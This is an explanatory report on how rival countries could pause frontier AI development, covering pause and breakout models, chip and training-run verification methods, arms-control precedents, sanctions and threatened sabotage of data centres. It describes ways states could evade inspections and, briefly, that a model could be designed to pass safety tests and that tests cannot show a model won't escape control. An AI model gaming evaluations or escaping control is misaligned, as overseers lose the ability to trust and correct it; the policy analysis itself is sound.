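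Rendall and colleagues reply that racing is also dangerous for the country that hopes to win. The United States may not come first. If a state believes that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, it may attack before that happens, and a dispute over Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, could more easily become a war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would go to war over research that looks harmless, but think it might if its rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, in which case American haste could push it into a race.

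Grace, however, argues that if fear of China is all that keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in a good position to propose that both slow down, and could expect the United States to accept.

### Spending a lead without an agreement

A country that is far enough ahead can slow down without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". This does not require other countries' consent or a powerful international authority. But the slowdown can last only as long as the lead, and a country that races to build a lead first may leave everyone less time.

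A country can sometimes benefit from slowing down alone, even if it loses its lead. Grace built a simple spreadsheet model in which unsafe AGI has a 7 per cent chance of destroying humanity and a 7 per cent chance of making a mediocre future permanent. The rival puts all its effort into speed and is somewhat more likely to choose a bad future. Half of the cautious side's safety work also benefits the rival. The cautious side does best by putting all its effort into safety, though it is then certain to lose the race, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than the chance of winning with an unsafe one. In TIME, Grace lists other factors that could change such a result, including how much a slower pace improves safety and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster.

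The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from. *America First*, an online essay, goes further, saying that only one country can produce a frontier model, so the United States may not need China's agreement. These arguments are partly supported by the fact that Chinese developers use distillation and rented or smuggled American chips. Still, the best Chinese models have trailed by only about half a year, and those models would keep working if American companies stopped.

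### How long a lead lasts

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to calculate how long a leader could wait. The model covers a future period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get through this period, and a follower starts six months behind.

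The follower advances in two ways, through its own research and by learning from the leader. If its own research adds a units of capability a month, and it closes a share δ of the gap G each month by learning, its speed is a + δG. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks and there is less left to learn, so the follower slows down. In the simplest version of the model, where a is constant, it catches up after

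T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

If a follower initially gets about four-fifths of its speed from learning from the leader, it needs about twice its original lag to catch up after the leader halts. The result is similar in Gan's fuller model, in which research also speeds up. There, the follower initially draws 81 per cent of its progress from the leader and needs 12 months to catch up after a halt.

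Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month wait from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not from measurements of China, and worked backwards to find that learning must account for 81 per cent. With the same 12-month wait, the simpler formula gives 94 per cent for a four-month lag and 58 per cent for an eight-month one. The model therefore gives a reason why a halted leader might stay ahead for longer than its lead, but no independent evidence that it would stay ahead for a year.

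Gan also compares domestic policies in the case where the follower races. The table gives the probability of a global catastrophe, assuming it would be 75 per cent if the leader developed AI alone at full speed.

| Leader's policy | If the first country to finish ends the danger | If both countries' programmes run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
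| 5% of compute on capabilities, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Older AI systems only for AI research | 87% | 97% |

The last two policies resemble options that the AI Futures Project proposed for the United States. They make the leader's programme safer but slow it near the end, when its models are most capable, which lets the follower catch up. A pause looks much better, but most of its benefit depends on the assumption that the first country to finish can somehow end the danger from the other's programme. If it can't, the follower's reckless programme continues and the leader's pause achieves little.

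### The shrinking response window

A leading country that pauses alone has to restart before the follower catches up. If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, and they can do safety research for longer. But either could secretly resume, so Gan asks under what conditions an agreement gives each country a reason to comply.

In one model, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both countries halt, 3.2 if it breaks the halt and its rival doesn't respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival races. The 2.5 comes from valuing survival at 1 and control of the future at 4. Countries that both halt share control equally, so each gets 1 + 2 = 3. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a loss of 0.2 from pausing, the payoff is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. Racing gives a country a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and without monitoring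 both countries race.

Monitoring changes the game. Suppose it would detect a breakout m times a month on average, and the other country has w months to respond by restarting its own programme. The chance of detection in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that is caught ends up in the race, with 1.0, and one that isn't gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good as this gamble if

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w.

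In Gan's model, a country gains 2.2 over the race from an undetected breakout and 1.5 from a mutual halt. Monitoring has to deter breakouts, and countries have to be willing to pay for it. It costs each country 27m, where m is the monthly detection rate. Countries will pay no more than the 1.5 they gain from the halt, so m can be at most 0.056, or about one detection in 18 months. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

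At the start of the pause, a follower that broke out would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that breaks out later has more chips and overtakes the frozen leader sooner. It would need 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 months after two years, although the visible gap between the two countries would not have changed. Once this window falls below 6.89 months, at month 18.9, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost more than the agreement is worth to the countries.

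| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Cheaper monitoring lets the countries buy more of it as the window shrinks. Gan estimates that matched safety research would cut the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third, making the halt more valuable and a breakout less tempting, so that a window of 5.44 months is enough. A follower with equal compute would still start six months behind, but it would catch up in 4.4 months, so an agreement could not begin at the original monitoring cost. In this model, as in that of Roussel and colleagues, nearly equal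 rivals have the most to fear from each other.

"Supportable" means only that a mutual halt is one stable outcome. A race between the two countries is another, so they would still have to trust each other enough to begin the halt.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan calls all his inputs an illustrative scenario and says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, so his figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. It is much shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's international plan, which Gan wanted to test, but other plausible inputs could give a longer or shorter period.

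Cooperation is hard to sustain when the risk of catastrophe from a race is either very high or low. In the example that gives 18.9 months, a race carries a 40 per cent risk. Gan's simulation of the same scenario puts the risk at 80 per cent for a race and 2.3 per cent for a 36-month mutual pause. At those levels, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, and the follower would know it, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower at the start. Cooperation can be sustained only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and only until month 10.4. If Gan lowers the risk at full speed from 75 to 25 per cent, countries gain so little from the halt that cooperation lasts only until month 0.1.

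In the model, with just enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, inspectors would detect a breakout in time in only 32 per cent of cases. A government worried about being overtaken would probably want much better odds. Keeping a breakout's chance of success to at most 10 per cent, even at the start of the pause, would require more than three times as much monitoring as the countries are willing to pay for.

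However, Gan may exaggerate what a successful breakout achieves. He counts a country as having lost when its rival passes the frozen frontier. In his simulation of a 36-month pause, a leader that waited until the scheduled end would still finish first, because the follower's own research is slow and the follower would no longer have anyone to learn from. A breakout would then be decisive only if a temporary lead were enough, for example to win a war.

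When Gan varied the inputs one at a time, the growth of compute and the cost of monitoring changed the date most. A halt that ended chip production would remove most of the growth in compute, so the window would shrink much more slowly unless one side secretly improved its algorithms. The cost of monitoring depends on how well one country can detect forbidden work in another, and Gan had no data for it.

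## Checking that another country has stopped

No government has ever monitored another's AI development under an agreement, so Li Gan had to invent the cost of detecting forbidden work abroad when he modelled a mutual pause between two rival countries. But researchers have worked out in some detail what the monitoring would involve. Much of it resembles domestic regulation, with registers of chips, visits to data centres and tips from employees, though inspectors abroad have no warrants or police.

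### When the host may be the violator

The host government decides where inspectors may go. It also controls the guards, the electricity records and the witnesses, and it may be running the forbidden project itself.

Inspectors have dealt before with governments suspected of breaking a treaty. In 2020, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member state of breaking the treaty's ban on using chemical weapons.

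Scher and Thiergart assume the violator is a state willing to spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and perhaps billions more on deceiving inspectors. They want checks to make cheating many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A 100-fold slowdown would lengthen a 116-day run on 10,000 H100s to about 32 years.

Under nuclear agreements, other countries can treat a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a sign of a violation, so inspectors do not always have to find the forbidden project. An AI agreement could make the refusal itself a breach.

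### Four claims to check

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four colleagues suppose that each country declares its large clusters and what it does with them. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- The declared work took place as described.
- The rules allowed that work.
- The declared chips did no other work on a large scale.
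- The country has no large clusters that it did not declare.

If all four are true, the country cannot have committed a large violation. A cheating government would choose the method least likely to be caught. If a system would catch false declarations 95 per cent of the time but hidden clusters only 20 per cent of the time, the government would use hidden clusters and have about a 20 per cent chance of being caught. It could also split a violation, doing part of the work on declared chips and part on hidden ones. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

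They consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, which leaves out many of the experiments that the broadest halt would forbid. They also doubt that verification could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely, because chips and algorithms improve.

### How ready the methods are

Ansari grades 20 ways to govern AI through hardware. The grades are deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no new science), needing research and development, and speculative. The methods most relevant to a halt come out as follows:

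| Method | What it could establish | Ansari's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Whether declared chips are present | Deployable now |
| Register of chips | Which chips a country admits to having, and where | Near-term |
| Location signals | Roughly where each chip is | Near-term in software; research needed for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Power measurement | Roughly how much computing a site does | Deployable now for rough estimates |
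| Limits on links between chips | That a group of chips would be very slow at large-scale training | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it |
| Rerunning declared work | That the work took place | Research needed |
| Checks built into chips | Which programs a chip has run | Research needed |

The methods most needed for a treaty between countries that distrust each other are the least mature, apart from physical inspection. Scher and Thiergart also think most of the technology needs years of development, but they are more hopeful about an agreement in the near future, because inspectors with enough access to a site can often work without the technology.

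### Counting and locating chips

The simplest system is a register of chips with visits to the declared sites, as a government would use at home. Inspectors need to look for only a random sample of the registered chips. If 500 of the 10,000 chips at a site were missing, a sample of 100 would include at least one missing chip 99 per cent of the time. If only 50 were missing, the chance would fall to 39 per cent, so inspectors would need repeated visits to find small losses.

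Cameras could watch the chips between visits, and joint teams could check everything that enters or leaves, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile factories. Scher and Thiergart think a register and inspections could be technically feasible within a year, and joint control of the gates within two years. Such a system would confirm only that declared chips are where they should be.

Chips could also help prove where they are. A server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers around the world would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key. If a government copied the key, another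 machine could answer while the real chip worked somewhere else.

### Watching chips from outside

Even when inspectors know where a chip is, they still have to find out what it is computing. Meters can measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions without reading any code. In one set of tests, software using power and network measurements recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who try to disguise their work. A state could, for instance, accept 20 per cent slower training to make the work look like inference.

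One remedy is to let inspectors read the code once, while the chips run an approved model, and record the chips' pattern of power use. Afterwards they would check only that the pattern stays the same.

Inspectors could also use the meters to estimate how much computing a site had done, then subtract the declared work and check whether the remainder was large enough for a forbidden run. A small error matters at a very large site, because one per cent of the 1.112 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 is about 11,000, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three and a half months. Baker and colleagues therefore consider outside measurements most useful early in an agreement, when a small amount of unexplained computing is less dangerous.

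Network taps would give more detail by copying a random sample of the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. The most thorough taps would have to be very close to the chips, in networking hardware that manufacturers would need to redesign. Precise checks might require one device per chip, or millions in all. The host country would also worry that the devices were being used to spy on it, so both sides would have to agree on a design, scan the finished devices and take some apart.

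If countries need an agreement soon, Scher and Thiergart favour removing the fast links between small groups of chips, a cruder method that a government could also use at home. Each group might have 128 chips, and inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. The limits might obstruct permitted services that move much more data, such as video generation. They also may not prevent all training. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and that one of these models needed its machines to synchronise only every 38 minutes.

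### Repeating the declared work

A more exact check is to repeat part of the declared computation. During training, the operator would regularly save the model's weights and record which data it used next. Inspectors would pick one stretch of the run at random, load the weights from its start and redo the training on a computer that both sides trust. If the result closely matched the next saved weights, the declared training probably took place. For a model already in use, inspectors could rerun a sample of users' requests and compare the replies.

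A computer that both sides trust is difficult to arrange. In one design, the inspectors supply and guard the chips, while the host controls the building and everything that leaves it, so that only a short result gets out. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. With either arrangement, the host still has to hand over code and weights, and a dishonest host might forge records of training that never happened. Researchers can test for some forgeries, but they have no practical method that is provably secure.

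### Checks built into the chips

An AI chip could keep a signed record of each program it runs, which would give inspectors more information than any outside measurement. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations and a feature called confidential computing, which runs programs in a protected area that even the chip's owner should not be able to read. A chip could also require a licence that inspectors renew periodically. In one proposal, the chip's speed would fall to 1 per cent if the licence expired.

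Nobody designed these features to withstand a government that owns the chips and can work on them in a laboratory. Researchers found 55 weaknesses in comparable security technology from Intel and AMD in 2024. If existing AI chips proved too insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has far more than 4 million AI chips.

Ansari argues that a state could open and alter a few chips, but that doing this to thousands would be prohibitively expensive. Hidden flaws that a state inserts during design or manufacture are a greater danger, because they would affect a whole production run. Since no chip can be completely tamper-proof, Ansari thinks the aim should be to make tampering leave evidence that inspectors can find later.

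A sealed box containing the AI chip and a small second processor to monitor it could be quicker to introduce than a new chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version that only proves location would take one or two years to develop and another year to make and fit. The concentration of chipmaking would let governments impose more ambitious built-in checks, but Ansari estimates that it could erode between about 2032 and 2036, perhaps before those checks were common. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic experts expect such checks to reach mass production in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think they are impossible.

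### People and intelligence agencies

Large AI projects involve many people who might reveal a violation. The papers describing OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively, and these counts leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees some of their employer's declarations in confidence and letting them meet inspectors regularly in person. An engineer who knew a declaration was false could then report it without finding an inspector in secret.

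Inspectors could also interview staff about an agreed list of subjects and look for contradictions in their answers. Both methods are ready to use, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose a few loyal people and watched them closely. Even if AI systems replaced the researchers, people would probably still build the sites and could report them.

Intelligence agencies can monitor a country without its permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, not from its own work. Smaller countries might rely on the United States and China to watch each other, but they would have few ways to check an accusation by one against the other.

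Human sources also make technical cheating riskier. A manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally leaves a paper trail and needs approval at several levels. Secretly weakening a chip's security would therefore involve more people who could report it.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

A country that opens its sites may give its rival useful military information. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but not so much that it becomes less secure. If no level of access satisfies both conditions, rivals keep arming even when both would be better off with a limit. The Belfer Center's seminar summary, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, adds that monitoring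 can reveal other capabilities or targets for an attack.

For AI, disclosing the location of data centres is probably the smaller problem. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, although each could have used the information to plan an attack. Model weights and training methods are more sensitive, because an inspector who copied them could use them directly.

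The best protection is to limit what leaves the trusted computer. A pass or fail result is one bit and a one-terabyte model is eight trillion, so inspectors who received only such results could hardly copy the model, as long as the computer had no hidden way of sending data. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential computing for safety tests with Anthropic, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the present technology would withstand every government.

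Tests that both sides agree on in advance reveal few secrets, but they leave no room to follow up on unexpected findings. Human inspectors can investigate these, but they remember what they see. One suggestion is for volunteer inspectors to stay physically isolated while they work. AI systems might eventually do the same job and have their memory erased afterwards, if both countries trusted them.

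Civilian uses of AI further complicate an agreement. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma of states that want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian uses. The same chips can run forbidden training or a popular chatbot, so an inspector has to check what they are being used for, whereas a missile is recognisable on sight.

### Chips at military sites

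Secrecy is hardest to overcome at military and intelligence sites, where even the number of chips may be secret. Their computers may run weapons simulations or analyse intercepted messages, and few governments would let a rival rerun that work to check it. Yet a state would have good reason to hide a forbidden training run at such a site.

An agreement could exempt chips at these sites, but only a very small number, because 1,000 H100s could complete a run of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, three times the EU's threshold.

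Limits on links would let inspectors check such a site without seeing its code, but they would still need to enter it. Secure location signals would not require entry and might reveal only a chip's general area, but they would not show what the chip was computing, and the tamper-resistant version does not exist yet. For now, a government that will not admit inspectors to its military sites can offer little beyond its word, which other countries would have to check through their intelligence agencies.

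### Who could approve a safe project

An agreement that allowed safe projects to go ahead would need someone to decide which ones were safe. Within one country, a company can show its evidence to a regulator that does not compete with it and punishes its own staff for leaks. Carlsmith finds it much harder to imagine an international equivalent. If American developers had to explain their methods to a body with Chinese staff, or with staff secretly working for China, the American government would assume that the Chinese government would learn those methods. China would have the same worry about Americans.

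A leak would also weaken the halt. A secret project short of chips could use the stolen methods to train a stronger model with the chips it had, so each approval might shorten how long the rest of the agreement held.

The countries could share all their methods openly, but the leader would lose much of its lead and might regret it if the agreement later collapsed. They could also look for neutral experts. Baker and colleagues think countries would trust a third party more readily than a rival to act in good faith, but a third party might take longer to set up and would lack the great powers' intelligence services. As a compromise for interviews, they suggest a national verification office that employs citizens of other countries. Carlsmith hopes AI systems might eventually judge the evidence without passing it on. Or the countries could approve nothing, which avoids this problem but leaves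 no agreed way to resume development.

### What happened under other treaties

Nuclear safeguards are the most developed precedent. Countries declare their nuclear material, and the IAEA checks their accounts with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. It also examines facilities while they are under construction, so that the owner cannot add hidden rooms or pipes. It reports apparent violations to the UN Security Council, because it cannot punish violators itself.

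Like nuclear material, chips are expensive, countable and difficult to produce. But nuclear material is radioactive, which helps inspectors detect it, while a chip in a crate looks much like any other computer part. The nuclear inspection system also took decades to build. Baker's earlier study, which Ansari quotes, concluded that "with certain preparations" the difficulties of checking AI agreements could fall to levels that nuclear inspectors had managed.

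A country can withdraw access after granting it. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia limited long-range nuclear weapons and let each side inspect the other. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency arrangements a year after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

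The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, gives inspectors unusually broad rights on paper. Members declare their weapons and relevant factories, and the OPCW checks the declarations through visits and data (OPCW, *Three Types of Inspections*). A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection at short notice and at any location. Gade (2013), who was the OPCW's chief chemical weapons inspector for nearly a decade, calls this right the treaty's most significant feature.

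No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the treaty's first years without requesting one. Nor did any member request one after a gas attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people and injured more than 500 in April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described such a request as uncharted territory. One plausible reason members have not made a request is that an accuser might have to reveal its sources, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

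The OPCW still investigated Syria by other means. Its director-general can send a fact-finding mission after serious allegations that someone has used chemical weapons (International Peace Institute, 2017). This works because an attack leaves victims and traces, which a secret training run would not. The halt would already have failed by the time anyone noticed the new model in use.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Countries negotiated for years over a protocol to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect its defence and commercial secrets. Since 1987 the UN Secretary-General has been able to investigate reports that someone has used biological weapons, but these investigations do not show whether a laboratory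 is developing them.

### Whether a complete stop is easier to check

David Krueger wants countries to dismantle the supply chain for AI chips. He argues that once governments had agreed to a complete stop of this kind, it would be easier to enforce than rules for developing AI safely. He sets aside the difficulty of persuading them to agree.

He first argues that every agreement depends on knowing where the chips are, but that as long as factories keep running, new chips can always go missing. If an American shipment disappeared, China would have to believe that the Americans had lost it and were not using it in secret.

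The work that is still permitted is also a problem. Allowing only a list of approved existing models is fairly simple, and Krueger counts this as a kind of stop, but users could still split a forbidden research task into requests that each look harmless. If new models also had to be added to the list, the two countries would need to agree on what was safe. Tests cannot yet prove that a model will not escape control, and a developer could design a model to pass them.

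He also expects a breach to be less urgent after a complete stop. A government that still had chips could renounce the treaty and start training at once, or modify an existing model within days. If nobody had the chips or the factories, rebuilding them would probably take years, leaving time to negotiate.

The four claims that Baker and colleagues want inspectors to check make it possible to test much of this argument:

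| What inspectors must check | All AI chips switched off or destroyed | Only existing models may run | New models allowed if safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undeclared work on known chips | Only that the chips are off or gone | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy of declared work | No | Yes, for inference | Yes, for inference and training |
| Whether declared work is allowed | No | Compare models with a list | Judge whether each new model is safe |

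Krueger is right about the last three rows. Inspectors can check that a machine is off far more easily than they can judge a new model, and they would not need to see anyone's methods. Carlsmith's worry about leaks from an approving body therefore supports Krueger's claim about checking, although the two disagree about what the treaty should do.

Hidden chips weaken the argument, because searching for old ones is probably the hardest task and would still be necessary under a complete stop. Each hidden chip would also matter more once frontier development stopped. Scher and Thiergart expect that if large training runs were illegal, violators would spread them over many small sites instead of the few big ones that developers use when training is legal.

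A complete stop might also have to cover research into algorithms, while an agreement that limited only large training runs could leave most of that research alone. In this respect, a complete stop would be harder to check.

Carlsmith's main objection is that a stop with no way to approve safe projects would be a serious policy mistake, because it could also halt safety research and governments would be less likely to adopt it. But he accepts that a simple stop might still be worthwhile at first if further progress were extremely dangerous and any alternative were too complicated.

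Krueger's decision to set politics aside is also open to question. Whether countries sign a treaty and whether they obey it both depend on what their governments want, so it is not obvious why only obedience should count. Krueger answers that one can imagine choosing a policy without imagining control over how people respond to it. That is a reasonable way to compare enforcement, but someone could still prefer rules that preserve more of AI's benefits, even though they are harder to check.

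Older treaties do not settle whether a complete ban is easier to check. The biological weapons treaty is a complete ban and is nearly impossible to check, while nuclear safeguards detect many violations even though they allow countries to run reactors. Inspection seems to depend more on having something to measure, and permission to measure it, than on whether a ban is complete. Inspectors can measure AI chips, but not a judgement about whether a model is safe, which again favours Krueger's position on new models.

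His point about time applies fully only if countries destroy their chips and close the factories. Most proposals that keep existing models in use would leave large data centres standing. A government with a site the size of Colossus 2 could expel the inspectors, restore the fast links between its chips and complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten days if the chips ran at their rated speed.

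## Countries that refuse or cheat

An inspector who finds a secret data centre can only report it, and other governments must then decide how to respond. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. A halt that binds both countries would therefore depend on what action each was willing to take against the other.

Other countries might have years to put pressure on a country that never joins an agreement, but they would have much less time to stop a member that expelled the inspectors and started training.

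### How long a breakout takes

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to get from what the rules allow to what they are meant to prevent. In nuclear arms control, it is the time a country needs to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. The response window is the part of that time left after others notice. If a forbidden training run takes 116 days and inspectors discover it on day 60, the response window is 56 days. If governments then argue for a month, they have 26 days left to act.

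The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to lengthen the country's breakout time, the time it would need to get enough enriched uranium for a bomb. American officials thought this was two or three months, and the deal was meant to keep it to at least a year. Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It also agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, at a concentration of 3.67 per cent or less. The limit on concentration was important because uranium enriched to 20 per cent has already had about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

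In an AI agreement, chips would correspond to the centrifuges and permitted models to the uranium. Krueger's case for dismantling the chip industry is based on the first and last rows of this table. The middle rows use chip production times and training speeds from earlier sections.

| What the violator still has | What it must do | Rough breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and a capable existing model | Modify the model or use it in forbidden ways | Days or weeks |
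| 100,000 connected H100s | Train a new model with 10²⁷ FLOP | About four months |
| Chip factories but no AI chips | Make and install chips, then train | At least ten months |
| Neither chips nor factories | Rebuild the supply chain | Years |

The ten months consist of three in the factory, three for installation and four for training, but a factory would probably need more than three months to make 100,000 chips. The last row also applies only if the violator has no hidden chips.

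How long a violator would need to build a dangerous model depends on how capable AI systems are when development halts. AI systems now help to build their successors, so the last advances before a dangerous model could take less time than earlier advances of the same size. A halt at a level where models are harmless in themselves might still leave a violator too close to a dangerous one.

The catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of how long a violator would have to wait before it could train a dangerous model. Suppose the violator has as much compute as the leading training run used, a dangerous model would take 100 times as much, and the compute needed halves every eight months. The wait would be about 53 months. If governments froze development later, when a dangerous model took only 10 times as much compute and AI assistance had cut the halving time to four months, the wait would be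 about 13 months.

One proposal modelled on the Iran deal would set the permitted level by estimated breakout time, aiming for two to three years in the hope that the true figure was at least one. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authorities would lower the permitted level or reduce the number of chips that any organisation could hold. They might also have to destroy the weights of the strongest existing models.

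Nobody can yet measure breakout time for AI nearly as well as for uranium. Deleting the leading companies' models might add only months to breakout time, since anyone can download open models that are not far behind. Most of the extra time would have to come from having fewer chips.

### Embargoes, sanctions and restarting

Other countries have five main ways to respond. The timings below are rough judgements, and no government has publicly admitted to sabotaging or attacking another's AI project.

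| Response | How soon it could work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold chips and equipment | New deliveries stop within days; installed chips keep running | The target builds its own supply chain |
| Restrict other trade | Months or years | Retaliation and higher prices at home |
| Resume development | Weeks or months, if staff and machines are ready | The race begins again |
| Sabotage | Hours or weeks, after long preparation | Retaliation, perhaps for only a short delay |
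| Military attack | Hours or days | War |

A chip embargo would work best against a holdout with few chips and no factories. Barnett thinks other countries could manage a small number of holdouts through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, unless the holdouts had large numbers of untracked chips. An embargo would do little to stop a breakout by China, because a tenth of the computing power its companies owned at the end of 2025 could finish a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in under four months.

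Chips that stopped working without regular licence renewals would make an embargo take effect much faster, if engineers could make such a system secure. If the United States were the holdout, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in principle cut off its supplies, but all three rely on American military protection.

Broader sanctions can be announced quickly, but they change a government's behaviour slowly. The Security Council imposed an almost complete trade embargo on Iraq four days after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Iraqi troops were still in Kuwait five months later, when a military coalition attacked. Iran faced UN sanctions over its nuclear programme from 2006 and much harsher American and European ones from 2012, and agreed to initial limits on the programme in November 2013. Sanctions on a large economy would also hurt the countries that imposed them. When China restricted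 exports of rare earth metals and magnets during a trade dispute in 2025, some foreign car factories had to stop work.

In Gan's model, a government responds to a rival's breakout by resuming development, and it has less time to respond the longer a pause lasts. Resuming requires no coalition, but it ends the halt. A government can restart quickly only if it keeps its researchers and data centres ready, which would look to its rival like preparation for a breakout.

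### Trade measures in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known success of trade measures against countries that refuse to join a treaty. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. A country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers unless it showed it was keeping to the limits anyway.

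The treaty also made joining cheaper. Developing countries had ten extra years to meet the limits, and in 1990 richer members agreed to a fund that would pay for those countries to switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and the world has since stopped making almost all of the chemicals the treaty controls. It is hard to separate the effect of the trade measures from the effects of the fund and of affordable substitutes.

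Some producers still cheated on the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. A year later researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. Because the ozone layer changes slowly, the treaty survived a violation that went unnoticed for about six years. An AI halt might not survive a six-month violation, and a secret training run leaves nothing in the air for scientists to measure.

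An AI agreement could copy the trade rules by refusing chips, cloud computing and spare parts to non-members. It could also offer members access to approved models. But no substitute gives a country what it hopes to gain from superintelligence, so a government that expects to dominate the world with it might stay out anyway.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a treaty to stop AI would be "toothless" without verification and the threat of force. They think rival states will hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that tries to gain control of the world through AI. Dan Hendrycks runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time.

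*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country that builds superintelligence and controls it could dominate all the others, and that if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Its rivals have a reason to stop the project either way, and they could sabotage it because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to begin. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch nuclear weapons because both would be destroyed.

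The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what a project was doing. Insiders or hackers might then corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often, and since training runs often go wrong anyway, the victim might not notice. If that failed, a state could openly attack the software that runs a site's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to agree on these steps in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They say they are describing an existing incentive and do not advocate attacks.

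Their plan would let ordinary AI services continue, and they hope that countries could eventually develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision. Although this isn't a halt, the same threats could be used to enforce a treaty.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that nobody would know when to attack. Hendrycks has suggested acting when thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. Waiting for that would leave little time if progress then became very fast, and companies could automate research so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack.

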